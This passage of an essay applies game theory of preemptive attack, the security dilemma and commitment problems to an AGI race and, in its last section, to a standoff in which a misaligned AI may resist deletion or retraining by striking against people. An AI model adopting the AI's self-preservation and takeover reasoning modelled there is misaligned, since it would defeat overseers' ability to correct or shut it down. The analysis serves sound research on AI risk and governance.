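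How much risk is acceptable also depends on the potential gain. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) weighs a risk of extinction from AI against faster economic growth. Diminishing marginal utility gives people who are already rich a reason to refuse such a gamble, but that reason doesn't apply when the potential gain is survival.

### What waiting is worth

A gamble that is better than never acting may still be worse than acting later. Suppose a party facing a lasting 1 percent annual hazard, with *g* at 0.99, could end it today at a 20 percent risk of ruin. Acting now is better than never acting, because the risk is well below the break-even level of about 50 percent. If another year of preparation would bring the risk below 19.4 percent, however, the party should wait, even though it has to survive the extra year first.

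Waiting can also bring information. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, described the value of keeping a choice open when a decision is irreversible. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest case, in which a landowner can develop a wild tract now or later but can never restore it. Let *W* be the later benefit of leaving it wild and *D* the later benefit of developing it, both uncertain today. The option value is

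E[max(*W*, *D*)] − max(E[*W*], E[*D*]),

where E stands for the expected value. The first term is what the owner can expect by learning the benefits before choosing, and the second is what they can expect by choosing now on the averages. The difference is never negative, and it does not depend on the owner's being averse to risk.

Fisher shows that this has the same form as Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's theory of business investment. Suppose a factory costs 1,500 to build and makes one item a year forever. The item sells for 200 this year, and from next year it will sell for either 300 or 100, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building now has an expected profit of 700. Waiting a year, and building only if the price has risen, raises the expected profit to about 818 in today's money, so a firm that builds as soon as it expects a profit gives up about 118.

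A first strike is irreversible in the same way. Suppose a party thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival is hostile. A hostile rival will certainly ruin the party unless the party strikes, a peaceful one never will, and a strike carries a 10 percent risk of ruin whenever it is made. Striking now is therefore safer than never striking, which carries a 20 percent risk. But if the party will learn the rival's intentions within a year, it can wait and strike only if the rival is hostile. Its risk is then 10 percent of 20 percent, or 2 percent, so the option to wait raises its chance of survival by eight percentage points compared with striking now.

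According to the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, this kind of value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and the opportunity to learn. Without learning, the party would face the same choice next year. The information must also be good enough to change what the party does. If intelligence gives a false alarm on 10 percent of peaceful rivals, it must detect more than 60 percent of hostile ones. At 60 percent, a report of no threat still leaves a 10 percent chance that the rival is hostile, which equals the risk of striking. At 80 percent, waiting carries a 6.4 percent risk of ruin and is better than striking now.

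Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not the land was developed. If a party could learn only by acting, it would learn nothing by waiting. Striking is a poor way to learn about a rival's intentions because the attack may change them, but a party can often learn about them by sending inspectors or making a limited offer.

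The case for waiting weakens if the chance to act may disappear. Let *c* be the probability that a hostile rival attacks, or grows too strong to stop, before its intentions become clear. Waiting then carries a ruin probability of

0.2 × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.1] = 0.02 + 0.18*c*,

which exceeds the 10 percent risk of striking now once *c* is above 44 percent. This is the logic of wars that states fight because power is shifting, and of races in which a rival's head start removes the value of waiting. But the chance to act has to be closing quickly. If *c* is 20 percent, waiting carries a 5.6 percent risk of ruin, little more than half the risk of striking now. An official who calls for a strike because time is running out should therefore have to estimate both how soon the chance will be gone and how soon better information will arrive.

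## See how a precaution looks from the other side

A party waiting for better information will usually take precautions, and its rival has to guess what they are for. A fleet or a larger army can make the party safer from attack, but it can also make the party's own attack more likely to succeed. The rival then has more reason to arm or strike, so the precaution can increase the danger it was meant to reduce.

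### The security dilemma

The security dilemma, as Jervis (1978) defines it in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, is that the steps a state takes to make itself safer often make other states less safe. A householder who puts bars on the windows alarms only burglars, but Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, and any such navy could also raid coasts and cut off trade. Before the First World War, Foreign Secretary Edward Grey told the king that a superior German fleet would allow Germany to conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct, because the British often overlooked that German colonies and trade were vulnerable to Britain.

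Planners can also overlook the possibility that both sides will hold back. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway near the Persian-Afghan border. It covered what would happen if only Britain built one, only Russia did, or both did, and concluded that Britain should build. It left out the possibility that neither would.

Jervis lists several changes that make cooperation more likely. Each raises the strike threshold, *G*/(*G* + *A*), or lowers the expected chance of attack. Making mutual restraint more valuable, or an attack on a restrained rival less profitable, increases *G*. Making it less harmful to be attacked while restrained, or more harmful for both sides to strike, reduces *A*. Jervis thinks the harm from being exploited drives the dilemma most strongly, and that the most extreme such harm is the loss of sovereignty.

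A state that can survive the first blow can wait to see what its rival does and then respond. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could wait until an aggressor's intentions were clear. Austria had strong powers on its borders and would have been in grave danger by then, so it claimed the right to interfere in its neighbours' internal affairs, which made it a threat to others.

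A party that protects itself can become less inclined to strike first while making its rival more inclined to do so. In the earlier game, mutual restraint is worth 10 and striking first is safe. Suppose each party would lose 20 if the other struck first, which gives both a strike threshold of 12 percent. One party then buys missile interceptors that reduce its own loss to 7 and raise its threshold to 50 percent. Because the interceptors would also stop the rival's retaliation, the rival would be defenceless after an attack. Its loss therefore rises to 1,000 and its threshold falls to 0.2 percent. If the rival thinks there is a 1 percent chance of attack, it should have held back before the purchase but should strike after it.

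According to Jervis, the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether states can tell defensive arms from offensive ones. The two conditions combine in four ways.

| | Defensive arms look like offensive ones | Defensive arms are recognisable |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack has the advantage** | States need arms that threaten others, and nobody can tell why a rival is buying them | Purchases give warning of an aggressor, but an aggressor that is ready may win quickly |
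| **Defence has the advantage** | Purchases cause alarm, but a state can be safe with fewer arms than it would need for conquest | A state can protect itself without alarming anyone |

Bayes' rule shows why it matters whether arms can be recognised as offensive or defensive. Suppose a rival has a 10 percent chance of being hostile, and a hostile rival would certainly buy a particular weapon. If 80 percent of peaceful states would buy it too, seeing the purchase raises the chance that the rival is hostile to only 12 percent. If the weapon is useful mainly for attack, so that only 10 percent of peaceful states would buy it, the chance rises to 53 percent. In both cases a rival that doesn't buy the weapon must be peaceful, but when most peaceful states want it, few of them can reassure others by going without it.

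### Can fear feed on fear?

The security dilemma explains why each side might be afraid, but not how far the fear can grow. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether a small chance of attack between rational players who understood their situation could grow through a "multiplier" effect as each side worried about the other's worries.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) describes a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But either might shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

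Schelling first tried assigning a separate probability to each layer of guessing, but found that nothing connected one layer to the next. He then set up a game in which mutual restraint is worth 1 to each player and mutual attack is worth 0. A surprise attack is worth 0.5 to the attacker and −0.5 to the victim. Each player also has a known chance of attacking irrationally or by accident after deciding to hold back.

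If each player has a 20 percent chance of attacking irrationally, a joint decision to hold back is worth 0.64 to each, while a player who chooses to attack gets 0.4. Both hold back, and each player's chance of attacking stays at 20 percent. If the chance is 80 percent, holding back is worth only 0.04 and attacking is worth 0.1, so both attack. The strike threshold for these payoffs is 50 percent. Below it, the chance of attack stays at its initial level. Above it, attack becomes certain, even if only one player's chance of irrational attack is that high, because the other player strikes first and the unreliable player anticipates this.

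This result depends on the strong assumptions that each player knows exactly how unreliable the other is and that both choose mutual restraint whenever it is the best outcome for both. The second assumption gives payoff dominance priority over risk dominance, as Harsanyi and Selten originally did. Schelling accepted that this assumption was questionable when peace was only slightly better than a successful surprise attack.

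In the same game, the ability to attack by surprise can hurt the player that has it. Suppose one player has a 60 percent chance of attacking irrationally and the other a 20 percent chance. The more reliable player does better by attacking, the other player knows this, and both end up with 0. If the more reliable player could not attack by surprise, and so gained nothing by attacking first, it would hold back and have an expected payoff of 0.08. The less reliable player would also be better off.

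Schelling did get a multiplier when he assumed that the householder and the burglar each become more likely to shoot as they get more frightened. Each one's fear then increases the other's, but neither is choosing rationally. A committee can behave in a similar way even if each member is rational. If its members have different thresholds for supporting an attack and attendance varies by chance, a majority for attack becomes more likely as the danger grows. Schelling then examined rational players who rely on an imperfect warning system.

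### Baliga and Sjöström's conflict game

Baliga and Sjöström (2011) show in *The Hobbesian Trap* that fear can also spread between two rational leaders if neither knows how costly the other finds aggression. Both leaders choose at the same time whether to strike or show restraint. The model can also describe an arms race, where the choice is whether to buy new weapons. The payoffs for the leader choosing the row are as follows.

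| | Other strikes | Other restrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Strike** | −*c* | *m* − *c* |
| **Restrain** | −*d* | 0 |

Here *m* is the gain from attacking a restrained opponent, and *d* is the cost of suffering an attack while restrained. Baliga and Sjöström interpret *m* as greed and *d* as fear, and assume that *d* is larger than *m*. Each leader also has a cost of attacking, *c*, which only that leader knows. It is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to *C*, and the two leaders' costs are independent.

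A leader whose cost is below *m* is a committed hawk, who strikes whatever the opponent does. A leader whose cost is above *d* is a committed dove, who restrains even when certain of an attack. Leaders in between want to do whatever the opponent does. For them, *G* is *c* − *m* and *A* is *d* − *c*, so the strike threshold is

(*c* − *m*)/(*d* − *m*).

A leader whose cost is only slightly above *m* therefore has a threshold close to zero. This leader much prefers peace to being attacked, but finds peace only a little better than striking, so a slight suspicion is enough to make them strike.

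Suppose *m* is 1, *C* is 10 and *d* is 5. Then 10 percent of leaders are committed hawks. Every leader knows that the opponent has at least a 10 percent chance of striking, so leaders with costs between 1 and 1.4 strike too. That raises the chance that an opponent strikes to 14 percent, so leaders with costs up to 1.56 also strike. Each round brings in fewer leaders than the last, and the process stops at a cost of about 1.67, when 17 percent of leaders strike.

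In general, if opponents with costs below *x* strike, a leader should strike when their own cost is below *m* + (*x*/*C*)(*d* − *m*). The spiral stops when this equals *x*, which gives a cutoff of

*x* = *mC*/(*C* − (*d* − *m*)),

as long as *d* is below *C*. The next table keeps *m* at 1 and *C* at 10. The share of committed hawks is therefore 10 percent in every row.

| Cost *d* of suffering an attack while restrained | Share that strikes after one round of fear | Share that strikes in the end |
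|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 11% |
| 5 | 14% | 17% |
| 9 | 18% | 50% |
| 12 | 21% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

When *d* is 9, four leaders strike out of fear for every one who strikes out of greed. Once *d* exceeds *C*, there are no committed doves left to stop the spread of fear, so everyone strikes, although 90 percent of leaders would restrain if they were sure the opponent would too. Baliga and Sjöström find the same argument in Hobbes, who wrote that because some people take pleasure in conquest, others who would be content with less must also expand to survive.

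Having fewer hawks helps only while *d* is below *C*. If *m* falls to 0.1, only 1 percent of leaders are committed hawks. The share that strikes drops from 50 to 9 percent when *d* is 9, but stays at 100 percent when *d* is 12.

Baliga and Sjöström's result depends on leaders' costs varying smoothly. Their earlier paper, *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), contrasts this approach with a model by Andrew Kydd in which every state is either greedy or wants security. If greedy states are rare enough in Kydd's model, the others have no reason to arm, so fear cannot spread. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, there are always some leaders who are only slightly less aggressive than those already striking. Their model is therefore most convincing when a government knows little about its rival's leadership. A government that can rule out near-hawks among its rival's possible leaders may be able to stop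 the spiral even if it can't rule out a hawk.

Domestic politics can make the spiral worse. Baliga and Sjöström describe "limited democracies", where leaders lose office only if they hold back while the other side strikes. If staying in office is worth 4 to each leader, this has the same effect as adding 4 to *d*. With *d* at 5, the share of leaders who strike rises from 17 to 50 percent, although the countries themselves have no more to fear than before.

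### What a terminal loss does to the spiral

A terminal loss corresponds to a very large *d*. When *m* is 1 and *C* is 10, any *d* of at least 91 makes everyone strike after a single round of fear. The leaders don't have to consider what the other thinks they think, because a 10 percent chance of meeting a hawk is enough to make them strike.

This interpretation treats striking as safe. Suppose instead that ruin is a loss of 1,000, and a party that holds back while the other strikes is certain to be ruined. If both strike, each has a 50 percent chance of ruin. If only one strikes, it has a 1 percent chance of ruin, which is an expected loss of 10, and it gains only 1 from attacking. Even a leader who loses nothing else by attacking would then prefer to hold back if the opponent does, so there are no committed hawks left to start the spiral.

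Peace is still fragile, because the leader with the lowest cost will strike if the chance of being attacked exceeds about 1.8 percent. Suppose a few possible leaders are fanatics who would strike even at the risk of their own ruin. If 1 percent are fanatics, nobody else strikes. If 2 percent are, leaders with costs below about 1.2 strike in self-defence, which raises the chance of attack enough to make everyone else strike too. A government estimating its rival's intentions therefore has to consider how many people on the other side might be indifferent to destruction, as well as how many would profit from war.

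### When fear produces restraint

In all these games, each side wants to be more aggressive if it expects aggression from the other. Game theorists call such actions strategic complements. Actions are strategic substitutes if each side wants to back down when it expects the other to be aggressive. The standard example is Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Each wants to drive straight if the other swerves, but would rather swerve than collide.

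Suppose two rivals are in a game of Chicken. Each gets 10 if both show restraint. If only one challenges, the challenger gets 12 and the one that yields gets 5. If both challenge, both are ruined and get −1,000. A party should then challenge only if it thinks the chance that its rival will challenge is below 0.2 percent. A higher chance is a reason to hold back, whereas in the earlier game, with a loss of 1,000 and a safe first strike, a chance of attack above 0.2 percent was a reason to strike.

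Both games involve a terminal loss, but different combinations of actions cause it. In the earlier game, a party is ruined if it holds back while the other strikes, whereas in Chicken it is ruined if both sides challenge and survives if it yields. Anyone analysing a real dispute therefore needs to work out which combination leads to ruin. If yielding means permanent subordination, the dispute is not a game of Chicken, even if war would be terrible.

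In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) use a bargaining game to find out when each pattern appears. Two sides share a disputed territory, and each can claim more of it. If only one makes a claim, the other can concede or fight. If both do, they fight. A side that moves first may have a better chance of winning. Neither side knows how much the other dislikes making a claim.

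In this model, the game has strategic complements if conflict does little damage and moving first is a large advantage, and strategic substitutes otherwise. A larger first-mover advantage makes restraint more dangerous against an aggressor, which favours complements, but it also makes challenging a restrained opponent more profitable, which favours substitutes. If each additional piece of land is worth less than the last, the first effect is stronger, because losing land hurts more than gaining the same amount helps.

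Suppose the whole territory is worth 1 to each side and any share is worth its square root, so half is worth about 0.71. If a conflict lowers each side's payoff by more than 0.21, the game always has strategic substitutes. If it lowers each payoff by 0.1, the game has strategic complements only if moving first raises the chance of winning from 50 percent to more than about 79 percent. If the land is valuable mainly as a whole, perhaps for national prestige, the game has strategic substitutes however much a conflict lowers payoffs, because each side would rather gamble on getting all of it.

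Even with strategic substitutes, making war more destructive can make conflict more likely. Baliga and Sjöström show that when conflict would do fairly little damage, increasing the damage makes a threatened side willing to concede more. Both sides then gain more from challenging, so they challenge more often and are more likely to end up in conflict. Once a threatened side would concede everything, increasing the damage further only makes challengers more cautious.

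A party in this bargaining game can avoid war by conceding, which the victim of a surprise attack can't do. Baliga and Sjöström point out that if players feared surprise attacks that led automatically to conflict, and if conflict were very damaging and moving first brought a large advantage, each side could have more reason to be aggressive when it expected aggression from the other (strategic complements). Their finding that the prospect of damaging conflict produces restraint therefore should not reassure two rivals who could each destroy the other without warning.

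### Weapons that deter and weapons that provoke

Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, study two groups that can each attack in any period, where any attack ends peace for good. They separate two motives for attack. The predatory motive, −*G* in the notation of the strike threshold, is the gain from attacking a peaceful opponent, compared with lasting peace. The preemptive motive, *A*, is the gain from attacking an opponent that is also attacking, compared with suffering the attack passively.

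If both sides know all the payoffs exactly, peace is possible as long as neither has a predatory motive. But if their estimates of what peace is worth differ slightly, peace lasts only if it is risk-dominant, as in other global games. More weapons can then make peace easier or harder to sustain, because an attacker suffers more even if the attack succeeds, but a side caught unprepared also suffers more.

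The figures in the next table illustrate this for two equally armed sides. Lasting peace is worth 10 to each.

| Weapons on both sides | Attack a restrained rival | Both attack | Restrain while the rival attacks | Strike threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 8 | 5 | 4 | 67% |
| Moderately destructive | 7 | 2 | −6 | 27% |
| Extremely destructive | −90 | −98 | −100 | 98% |

With moderately destructive weapons, attacking a peaceful rival is slightly less attractive than before, but a party that holds back now risks losing much more, so peace is no longer risk-dominant. With extremely destructive weapons, even a successful attacker suffers a disaster, and striking first offers little protection. Chassang and Padro i Miquel conclude that under general conditions nuclear weapons will typically deter attacks, whereas weapons such as semi-automatic guns may make conflict more likely. The payoffs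 in the last row hold only if an attacker cannot escape retaliation. If one side could destroy the other's weapons before they were used, its payoff from attacking could be close to 8 again, while its rival would still face ruin.

They also find that unequal strength can make peace easier to sustain. Two equal sides with moderately destructive weapons each have a *G* of 3 and an *A* of 8. The risk-dominance test multiplies the two sides' losses, which gives 9 for peace and 64 for war. If one side becomes stronger, it has less to fear, and its *G* and *A* both fall to 1. The weaker side now gains little from attacking, so its *G* rises to 8 and its *A* falls to 2. The products are then 8 for peace and 2 for war, so peace becomes risk-dominant. But the weaker side must keep enough weapons to make attacking it unprofitable. If it has none, the stronger side may have a predatory motive, and then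 mutual restraint is no longer an equilibrium.

For the same reason, purely defensive weapons can endanger peace. In a separate paper, Chassang and Padró i Miquel argue that when only one side acquires them, the other is less able to retaliate, so the stronger side is more tempted to attack. In their bargaining paper, Baliga and Sjöström add that a powerful missile defence could make conflict so much less damaging that strategic substitutes become strategic complements. Threats that used to make a rival back down would then make it more aggressive.

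### Why a declining side may fight now

The spiral depends on doubt about what the other side wants or will do. A war can also start when both sides know each other's aims and strength but expect the balance of power to change. Jervis notes that leaders who support the status quo cannot bind themselves or their successors to keep supporting it, because leaders, values and opportunities change. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and Robert Powell, among others, has analysed how it leads to war.

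Suppose two sides divide a territory that yields 100 in each of two periods. If they go to war in the first period, the winner takes everything in both periods, and each side loses 10 by fighting. The declining side has an 80 percent chance of winning now but only 30 percent in the second period. Fighting now is worth 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 to the declining side and 0.2 × 200 − 10 = 30 to the rising side. Both would do better with a peaceful deal that gave the declining side 80 in each period, since the declining side would get 160 in total and the rising side 40.

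The rising side has no reason to keep that deal in the second period. By then, fighting would be worth only 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 to the declining side, so the rising side can offer it 20 and keep 80. The declining side expects this and fights, because even getting the entire 100 in the first period would bring its total from peace to only 120. If its chance of winning fell only to 70 percent, it could expect up to 160 from peace, and a settlement would be possible. In this example, a decline leads to war only if it takes the declining side's chance of winning below 60 percent.

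The declining side is making a preventive attack, because it expects its rival to become stronger later. A preemptive attack, by contrast, responds to an attack that seems imminent. More information can calm a party that wrongly expects an immediate attack, but it wouldn't help the two sides in the example. They already have all the relevant information and lack a way to make the later promise binding.

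A permanent shift in power makes the commitment problem much worse. Suppose the territory yields 100 in every period, each period counts for 90 percent as much as the one before, and the winner of a war keeps the territory forever. A war now is worth 0.8 × 1,000 − 10 = 790 to the declining side. Even if the rising side offers everything in the first period, the declining side will fight if its chance of winning would later fall from 80 percent to below about 78 percent, a drop of little more than two percentage points. One generous period cannot make up for a smaller share in every later one.

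The rising side can make the same calculation. If it knows that its rival has a reason to attack before power shifts, it may strike first, even if it would have been content to grow peacefully. It also has reason to hide or speed up its growth, which gives the declining side less time to wait for reassurance. The declining side's preventive motive and the rising side's preemptive motive can then reinforce each other.

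In Baliga and Sjöström's bargaining model, a rising power becomes more aggressive as it gets stronger, while the established power becomes more willing to back down. If the established power starts out much stronger, conflict at first becomes more likely as the rising power grows. Once the rising power is strong enough, conflict becomes less likely because the established power gives up territory without a fight.

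They also find that a side may hold off on taking territory early because the side that loses land will have more reason to challenge the new border in the next period. In their two-period example, neither side makes a claim in the first period, although each would have done so with 20 percent probability if it had ignored the future. This restraint depends on the loser being able to try again, which is impossible after a terminal loss. A declining side that expects such a loss cannot treat giving way as a safe alternative to war.

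## Two worked cases: a race to build advanced AI and a standoff over shutdown

Researchers have used similar games to analyse two possible conflicts over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In a race, two companies or countries each try to deploy AGI first. In a standoff, people want to shut down or retrain an AI with its own goals, and the AI may resist. Either conflict could end in extinction or permanent subordination.

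### Why a shared catastrophe may not deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race between two rivals who can each deploy AGI at any time. Whoever deploys first is the leader, and the other is the follower. The system is safe with probability *π*, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If it is safe, it is worth *V*. The follower gets a share *S* of that, which Tan expects to be close to zero, and the leader gets the rest. If it is unsafe, each party loses *D*. Deploying costs the leader *I*. The expected payoffs are

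(1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I* for the leader, and *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D* for the follower.

Both parties face the same expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, so it cancels when a party compares leading with following. If *S* is below one half, leading is better whenever *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*), however large *D* is. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Suppose the system has a 90 percent chance of being safe, the prize is worth 50, deployment reduces the leader's payoff by 20, a catastrophe reduces each party's payoff by 1,000, and the follower gets no share of the prize. The leader's expected payoff is 45 − 100 − 20 = −75, and the follower's is −100. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, since each would get 0, but leading is still 25 better than following. If a catastrophe reduced each party's payoff by 10,000, the expected payoffs would be −975 and −1,000,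 and the difference would still be 25.

Tan's "suicide region" is the range of prizes for which a party would rather lead than follow, even though it expects a net loss from deploying. In the example it runs from about 22 to 133. If the loss from catastrophe is raised to 10,000, it runs from 22 to 1,133, so a worse catastrophe widens the range in which a party deploys at an expected loss. Even a party that deployed only when it expected to gain would deploy too early for the two rivals' combined good, because it would ignore the other's losses. In the original example, a planner who counted both parties' losses would wait until the prize reached 244.

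The race gets worse if each party thinks its own system would be safer. Suppose a party gives its own system a 90 percent chance of being safe and its rival's 80 percent. Deploying first seems to lower the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points, which is worth another 100. The party would rather lead than follow even if the prize were worth nothing. Both rivals can reason this way, although they cannot both have the safer system. Tan concludes that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race just by convincing people that *D* is larger. That belief would make no difference to rivals who consider their systems equally safe, and it would speed up those who trust their own more.

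### When the size of the catastrophe matters again

The cancellation assumes that somebody is about to deploy, because it compares leading with following. But if one party waits, its rival may wait too. Suppose the rival deploys with probability *p* if the party waits, and that a party which deploys now is sure to be first. In the example, deploying is worth −75 and waiting is worth −100*p*, so deploying is better only if *p* is above 75 percent. This is a strike threshold, with deployment as the strike, and it rises with the size of the catastrophe.

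The next table also covers a follower that loses more than the prize. Tan describes the follower as losing its sovereignty, but his equations give the follower a payoff of about zero when the leader's system is safe. The last column assumes that the follower is permanently subordinated in that case, and counts this as a loss of 1,000.

| Cost of catastrophe to each party | Deploy if *p* is above, when the follower only misses the prize | Deploy if *p* is above, when the follower is also subordinated |
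|---|---|---|
| 300 | 17% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 7.5% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 51% |

Fear of subordination therefore makes a party more willing to deploy, while fear of a shared catastrophe makes it less willing, unless it is certain that its rival will deploy anyway. Persuading both rivals that the danger of a shared catastrophe is real can help if each thinks the other might stop.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a similar conclusion in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), written for the American research organisation RAND. As Tan describes their model, mutual restraint becomes a stable equilibrium once the expected loss from misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend, exceeds the advantage of moving first. In the example, the expected loss is 100 and the advantage is 25, so each party does best to show restraint if the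 other does. Tan replies that their model applies before a race begins, when the parties can still choose whether to cooperate, while his applies once the race is under way and each party assumes its rival will accelerate. The disagreement is largely about *p*, which Tan in effect sets at 100 percent, an assumption about the rival that a government should check against evidence.

Even a party that is certain its rival will go ahead should ask how much risk its own project would add. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) examines this question for recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds a better one. Two parties each decide whether to start such a process. Each party that starts one gains a benefit of 1 and imposes an expected loss of *r* on both. If neither starts, both get 0.

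If the risks add up, two processes lower each party's payoff by 2*r*. Starting then changes a party's own payoff by 1 − *r*, whatever the other does. With *r* at 0.75, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each party gains 0.25 by starting, but if both start, each ends up with −0.5. With *r* at 1.5, neither should start, even if the other does.

The risks might not add up at all. If such processes either always end in disaster or never do, for instance, running two is no more dangerous than running one. With *r* at 1.5, a party then gets −0.5 if it starts and −1.5 if it holds back while the other starts. The game is now a stag hunt with a threshold of (*r* − 1)/*r*, or 33 percent, so starting is risk-dominant. But when *r* is above 2, the threshold is above 50 percent and holding back is risk-dominant. With *r* at 10, a party should start only if it is more than 90 percent sure that the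 other will.

Conitzer compares this game to two tenants in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one is going to light candles anyway, the other might as well enjoy some too. He finds it strange that both would end up lighting candles, since the natural starting point is a house without any. His best explanation is that the tenants have a habit of lighting tiny candles, which was always safe, and now the shops sell only large ones. AI developers may likewise expect each other to press ahead because they did so when the systems were less dangerous.

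Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between his two extremes. If so, even a party facing a determined rival has a limit on how much risk it can add before racing stops being worthwhile. If racing brings an expected gain of 25 and a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000, the limit is 2.5 percentage points of added total risk. If the loss is 10,000, the limit is 0.25 points. The cancellation effect is the special case in which racing adds nothing to the total risk.

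A second project could easily add that much risk. Its developers might make a mistake that the first team avoided, or their progress might push the first team to deploy early. Tan's formula for the probability of a safe system is 1 − *e*^(−*λτ*), where *τ* is the time spent on safety research and *λ* is how fast that research succeeds. If the planned research would make the system 90 percent likely to be safe, cutting the time by a tenth lowers that to 87.4 percent. The added 2.6 points of risk are enough to make racing a mistake in this example.

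### Making the leader pay or share

Tan proposes two remedies, one that makes deploying an unsafe system worse for the leader and one that makes coming second less bad. The first is a private liability that only the leader would pay, so it doesn't cancel out. A liability of 2*D*, which represents both parties' losses, gives the leader the same threshold as the planner. In the example, 2*D* is 2,000, but a liability of 250 is enough to remove the advantage of leading when the prize is 50.

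Nobody could collect a fine after an extinction, so Tan would make developers deposit the money beforehand. They would forfeit it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate, even if no harm followed. He accepts that no company or state could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and he considers the exact figure most useful for disasters that people would survive. But under his forfeiture rule, the deposit could be smaller than he suggests. In his equation, the leader pays only if the system is unsafe, which has a one in ten chance in the example. If every uncertified deployment forfeits the deposit, a deposit of 200 deters it as much as a liability of 2,000 that applies only to unsafe systems, though the scheme then depends on the certificates being reliable.

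The other remedy is to guarantee the follower a share of the prize. With a prize of 50, a share of 28 percent removes the advantage of leading, and a share of 45 percent matches the planner's threshold. With an equal split, nobody gains by leading, whatever the size of the prize. Tan suggests a "windfall clause", an agreement to share the profits from AGI. But the winner would have to keep this promise after gaining the overwhelming power it raced for, and a follower that doubts the promise will keep racing. A rising state's promise not to exploit its later strength has the same weakness.

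Inspections could also help by showing that a rival is still years from deploying, so neither party has to rush. Near the end of the race, though, inspections could show the trailing party that it is about to lose. Tan warns that it might then deploy an unsafe system in self-defence, and recommends combining inspections with a shared prize.

### A standoff between people and an AI

Each party in the race fears both its rival and the technology, whereas in the standoff the AI is one of the players. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider an AI with roughly human-level abilities and goals that partly conflict with its owner's. It is strong enough that a rebellion might succeed, but not strong enough to ignore the risk of failure.

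Under current law the AI is the company's property, and the company may delete or retrain it at will. The company has good reason to do so, since an AI that shares 40 percent of its goals is worth less to it than a replacement that shares 80 percent. The AI cannot achieve its own goals if the company deletes it, so it has a reason to resist. If it resists, the police and even the army would probably take the company's side. Salib and Goldstein expect each side to aim for a permanent victory, because a defeated opponent could recover and strike back.

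For people, striking means shutting down, retraining or taking complete control of the AI. For the AI, it means permanently preventing people from pursuing their own goals. Salib and Goldstein use these payoffs, with the AI's listed first.

| | People strike | People restrain |
|---|---|---|
| **AI strikes** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI restrains** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

They assume that a successful attacker takes the loser's resources, that attack has the advantage over defence, and that fighting destroys some of what the sides are fighting over, most of all when both attack. *G* is then 3,000 − 5,000 = −2,000, which makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma.

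That result depends on a lone attack being worth 5,000. If it were worth less than 3,000, perhaps because it often failed or destroyed what the attacker wanted, *G* would be positive and the game would be a stag hunt. If it were worth 2,500, *G* would be 500 and *A* would be 1,000, so each side should restrain if it thinks the chance of attack is below 33 percent. Restraint becomes risk-dominant only if a lone attack is worth less than 2,000. Salib and Goldstein accept that a stag hunt or a game of Chicken is possible. They chose the Prisoner's Dilemma because it fits many conflicts and is the hardest of the three to escape.

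Their table also gives the victim of a lone attack a payoff of 0, only 1,000 less than it would get from mutual attack. If defeat is terminal, the gap could be much larger. If a lone attack is worth 2,500, replacing the 0 with −100,000 lowers the threshold from 33 percent to 0.5 percent.

### Rights as a way out

Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening to punish the AI would not help, because it already expects deletion and has nothing more to lose, but that giving it something to lose might. They first consider granting it a right not to be deleted or forcibly given new goals. People could still make the AI work almost entirely for them, which in the example gives the AI a payoff of 1,500 and people 3,500. The AI obeys because rebelling against people who are ready to fight would give it only 1,000. People prefer making the AI work for them to leaving it alone, which gives them 3,000.

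This peace is fragile. If a lone attack had been worth 3,999 to begin with, people could not give up the 1,000 or more that the AI needs and still keep 3,000. The AI might also expect people to withdraw the right later, especially if they feared it was growing stronger. And if people became kinder and left the AI alone, it could get 5,000 by attacking. All three problems arise because people lose whatever the right gives the AI.

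Salib and Goldstein therefore propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as corporations already can. The two sides could then make ordinary trades that courts can enforce, whereas no court would be left to enforce a peace treaty after a takeover. An AI might, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. It would need property rights to keep its earnings and the right to sue to protect them from extortion.

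In Salib and Goldstein's example, each trade is worth 3 to each side, far less than the 5,000 from a successful attack. But an attack ends all future trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001 from peace, and Salib and Goldstein conclude that the two sides have escaped the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The rights have changed the game, but only into a stag hunt, because striking is still the best reply to an expected attack. If peace is worth 5,001, *G* is 1 and *A* is 1,000, so a 0.1 percent chance of attack is enough to make striking better. Restraint becomes risk-dominant only when peace is worth more than 6,000, which takes more than 2,000 trades. If the victim of an attack gets −100,000 instead of 0, it takes more than 35,000 trades. So rights that make peace barely profitable would not be enough for two sides that distrust each other, and the expected gains from trade would have to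 be much larger.

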